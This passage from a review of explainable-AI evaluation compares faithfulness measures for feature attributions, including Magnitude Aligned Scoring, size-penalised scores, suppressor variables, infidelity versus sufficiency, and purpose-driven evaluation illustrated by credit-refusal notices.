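Walker, Simon and colleagues prove in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that such a constant does not affect scores on four common image tests. They propose Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares two curves: the share of the output restored at each step, and the share of the total attribution used so far. MAS subtracts the average gap between the curves from the ordinary score as a penalty. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy map from a variant of Integrated Gradients had an ordinary insertion score of 0.992, and a sharper map from Guided Backprop had 0.975. After penalties of 0.183 and 0.067, their MAS scores were 0.809 and 0.908, so the sharper map ranked higher.

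It is less clear whether the reversal is an improvement. Guided Backprop did no better than random in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests, so a sharp map isn't necessarily faithful. MAS also assumes that the output should rise in proportion to the attribution used. If either of two phrases is enough for a prediction, restoring one brings back the whole output, so MAS insertion penalises an attribution that splits the credit fairly between them.

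A ranking also doesn't show where the important part of a map ends. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) compares two maps for one image of a handwritten digit on a noisy background. The larger map highlights most of the image.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Share of image highlighted | Score with size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
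| Compact | 0.981 | 0.118 | 0.247 | 0.617 |
| Large | 0.986 | 0.118 | 0.887 | −0.019 |

The large map scores slightly better on Insertion, and Deletion scores do not distinguish the two maps. Presumably both maps rank the digit's own pixels near the top, and the order of the rest hardly matters. The new score measures how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels, then subtracts the share of pixels highlighted. The compact map scores clearly higher on it, but nearly all of the difference comes from the subtraction, since the two maps scored 0.864 and 0.868 before it.

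Preferring small maps is reasonable if a person has to read them, but this preference concerns conciseness more than faithfulness, because a model may use most of an image. Singh and colleagues also trained an attribution method, LAX, on an approximation of the new score. On CIFAR-10, LAX came first on that score with 0.007, but Grad-CAM did much better than LAX on ordinary Deletion (0.384 against 0.581, where lower is better). The researchers explain the conflict by saying that an image can have several informative regions, but LAX's training would also give it an advantage on the new score.

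### Suppressor variables

In statistics, a suppressor variable is an input that helps a model only by cancelling noise. The uninformative features in Hooker and colleagues' artificial data are an example. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyses how attribution methods treat such variables. In the simplest case, the true class $z$ is 1 or −1, the inputs are $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise, and the model is $f = x_1 - x_2$. In the table, $\eta$ is 2 or −2, and removing an input means setting it to zero.

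| Class $z$ | Noise $\eta$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Intact output | Output without $x_1$ | Output without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

If a positive output means class 1, the intact model is always right. Removing either input leaves it right in two cases out of four. An accuracy test therefore rates the two inputs as equally important, although only $x_1$ is informative about the class. The gap in squared error is also small, with the average rising from 0 to 5 without $x_1$ and to 4 without $x_2$.

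In the second row, removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 2, so $x_2$ counts as evidence for class 1 in a removal test. Gradient × Input also gives $x_2$ a score of 2 and would do perfectly on the test. But it would be wrong to read that score as "this value of $x_2$ is a sign of class 1".

Wilming and colleagues derive the effect for noisier data, in which the best linear model can cancel only part of the noise. They use squared error and remove a feature by setting its weight to zero. The suppressor's importance is $\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$, where $\alpha$ is the model's weight on $x_1$, $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1^2$ is the variance of the noise in $x_1$. This is above zero whenever the noise is correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, their formulas give an importance of 1.02 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$.

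They count this as a failure because they define an important feature as one that is statistically linked to the true answer. But the removal test describes the model correctly, because the model depends on $x_2$ with a weight of −1. The disagreement is about what an attribution should explain. A developer checking which sensors a system needs would want to know about $x_2$. A doctor looking for signs of disease in a highlighted scan could be misled if the model used a patch of background only to correct for the scanner's brightness. The doctor cannot tell from a removal score which kind of importance a region has.

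### Tests of the tests

Tomsett and colleagues (2020) evaluated the measures themselves, using reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. According to Shanklin and colleagues, these tests showed that measures for image attributions did not all capture the same notion of fidelity. Walker and colleagues cite the same work as showing that common removal scores did not rank attribution methods consistently from one image to another, and that their rankings changed with the replacement value. In Walker and colleagues' own experiments, MAS was about twice as consistent as existing measures and 1.6 times as stable when the replacement changed.

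A measure must be reliable for its results to generalise from a sample of images, but reliability is not enough. A measure that always gave the best score to the map with the fewest highlighted pixels would be perfectly consistent but would provide no information about the model.

Chan and colleagues (2022) instead compared measures by how often they preferred faithful explanations to random ones. Zhao and Aletras used a similar check on their soft measures. A measure that often fails this check is a poor guide to faithfulness. Passing is weaker evidence, because telling LIME from random scores is much easier than telling LIME from SHAP. The check also requires an assumption about which explanations are faithful.

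Planting a shortcut in the training data avoids part of that assumption. A researcher could, for example, add a meaningless code word to some film reviews and label all of those reviews positive. If the trained model classifies a bad review as positive only when the code word is present, a faithful attribution should rank that word first. The researcher still has to remove the word to confirm that the model uses it, but this removal has fewer side effects than most because the training data contains many reviews with and without the word, so neither version is unfamiliar to the model, and the word has no other meaning.

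However, a planted word is easy to find, and an attribution method that finds one decisive token can still be wrong about predictions that depend on several words together. Synthetic datasets can include more complicated patterns, and Wilming and colleagues mention several benchmarks that do. But the designer of a dataset knows which features are informative and doesn't know which ones a particular network learned to use. A network may ignore an informative feature or rely on a suppressor, and an attribution that correctly reflects this would then score poorly.

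More recent work has not produced a generally accepted measure. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded that some fidelity measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) give a practical example with brain scans from 233 patients in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained an ordinary tumour classifier and another whose training encouraged its Grad-CAM maps to stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped.

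| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring pixel inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, which removes whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps from the second model pointed at the tumour more often, but one removal measure improved, one got worse and one did not change. For meningioma, one of the three tumour types, the pattern was the opposite, with worse Insertion and better Deletion. The disagreement may be partly noise, since the standard deviations are about as large as the overall differences and raw scores from two models are not strictly comparable. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so a map could point at the tumour and still miss what the model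 used. Akter and colleagues recommend reporting such disagreements instead of choosing the favourable measure, which seems right whatever causes the disagreement.

### Three measures with three different winners

Better measurement would not remove every disagreement, because some measures ask different questions. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity checks whether the scores predict the size of each change in output. If $\phi$ is the list of scores, $I$ a random change to the input and $s$ the model's output, then

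$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\right)^2\right]$$

and lower is better. Their example has four inputs, an intact output of 20, and a change that removes one input at a time. Removing inputs 1 to 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The inputs also interact, so removing two together can lower the output by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

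| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The measurements contain no errors, but each measure ranks a different attribution first, and any two measures rank some pair of attributions in opposite orders. The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 exactly predict the effect of removing any one input. But they come last on sufficiency, because their top two inputs, 1 and 2, produce an output of only 1 on their own, compared with 7 for inputs 2 and 3. Removing inputs 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, although their separate effects add up to only 3.

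Shanklin and colleagues write their three-part account of such measures as one formula:

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\left[\ell(\omega)\right]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ sets the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ is the assessment, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the aggregation. They fit eight existing measures into this form, and six of them appear below.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
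|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the selected tokens | Drop in output | Single value |
| AOPC | Inputs without the top one, two, three and more tokens | Drop in output | Average |
| Sufficiency | Input with only the selected tokens | Drop in output, sign reversed | Single value |
| Insertion AUC | Inputs with only the top one, two, three and more tokens | Output | Average |
| Infidelity | Inputs with random changes | Squared prediction error, sign reversed | Average |
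| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs without random groups of tokens | Actual drop paired with the group's total score | Correlation |

As the table shows, AOPC and comprehensiveness assess each response in the same way and differ only in the comparisons they make. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation use the sizes of the scores, so they can detect some errors that a ranking hides. Adding 0.30 to every score would change infidelity but not faithfulness correlation, because every group has the same number of tokens and all the totals would rise by the same amount.

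The formula does not cover every test in use. It excludes retraining, and it allows only output scores, which rules out HS-MSE because that test compares two hidden states. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation has a different conception of faithfulness from Shanklin and colleagues, who acknowledge that other conceptions are possible.

### Letting the intended use decide

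Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be read as several different claims. It might mean that the prediction depends on the top tokens, that those tokens are enough to support it, or that each score predicts the effect of a change. An evaluator has to choose which of these to test based on how the explanation will be used.

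Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the stated reasons with Baseline Shapley, which divides the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors in the application. The notice should explain why the lender refused this application instead of approving it, and help the applicant qualify, so a reference just above the approval threshold makes more sense than an excellent applicant. The purpose of an explanation could also help to choose the replacement value in a removal test, because a mask, a blur and a substitute word represent different alternatives to the original input.

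The purpose does not settle everything. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

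Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat such interactions.

On Shanklin and colleagues' view, MAS and the size-penalised score are each suitable only for some claims. MAS is suitable when people will read the sizes of the scores, and a size penalty when they need a short explanation. Both measures respond to a real weakness of existing tests, and both are meant as general replacements, but this view is more convincing than treating either as a better measure of faithfulness in general. However, a researcher who sees the results first can describe a purpose that suits the winning method. Stating the claim and the test before comparing methods would prevent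 that.

Ju and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using removal tests to compare attribution methods, because no removal operator is known to be faithful. They call such comparisons a "logic trap" and describe two others. One is treating human annotations as the correct answer. The other is calling an attribution unreliable because it differs between two similar texts with the same prediction, even though the model may have processed the texts differently.

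Their argument against human annotations itself relies on a removal test. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases, usually with little loss of confidence, and they concluded that it did not need the question in those cases. This is reasonable even though the model had never seen an empty question in training, because strange input is more likely to explain a changed answer than an unchanged one. The experiment also shows that a removal test can support a claim about faithfulness if the claim is narrow enough, in this case that the model could reach the same answer without the question.
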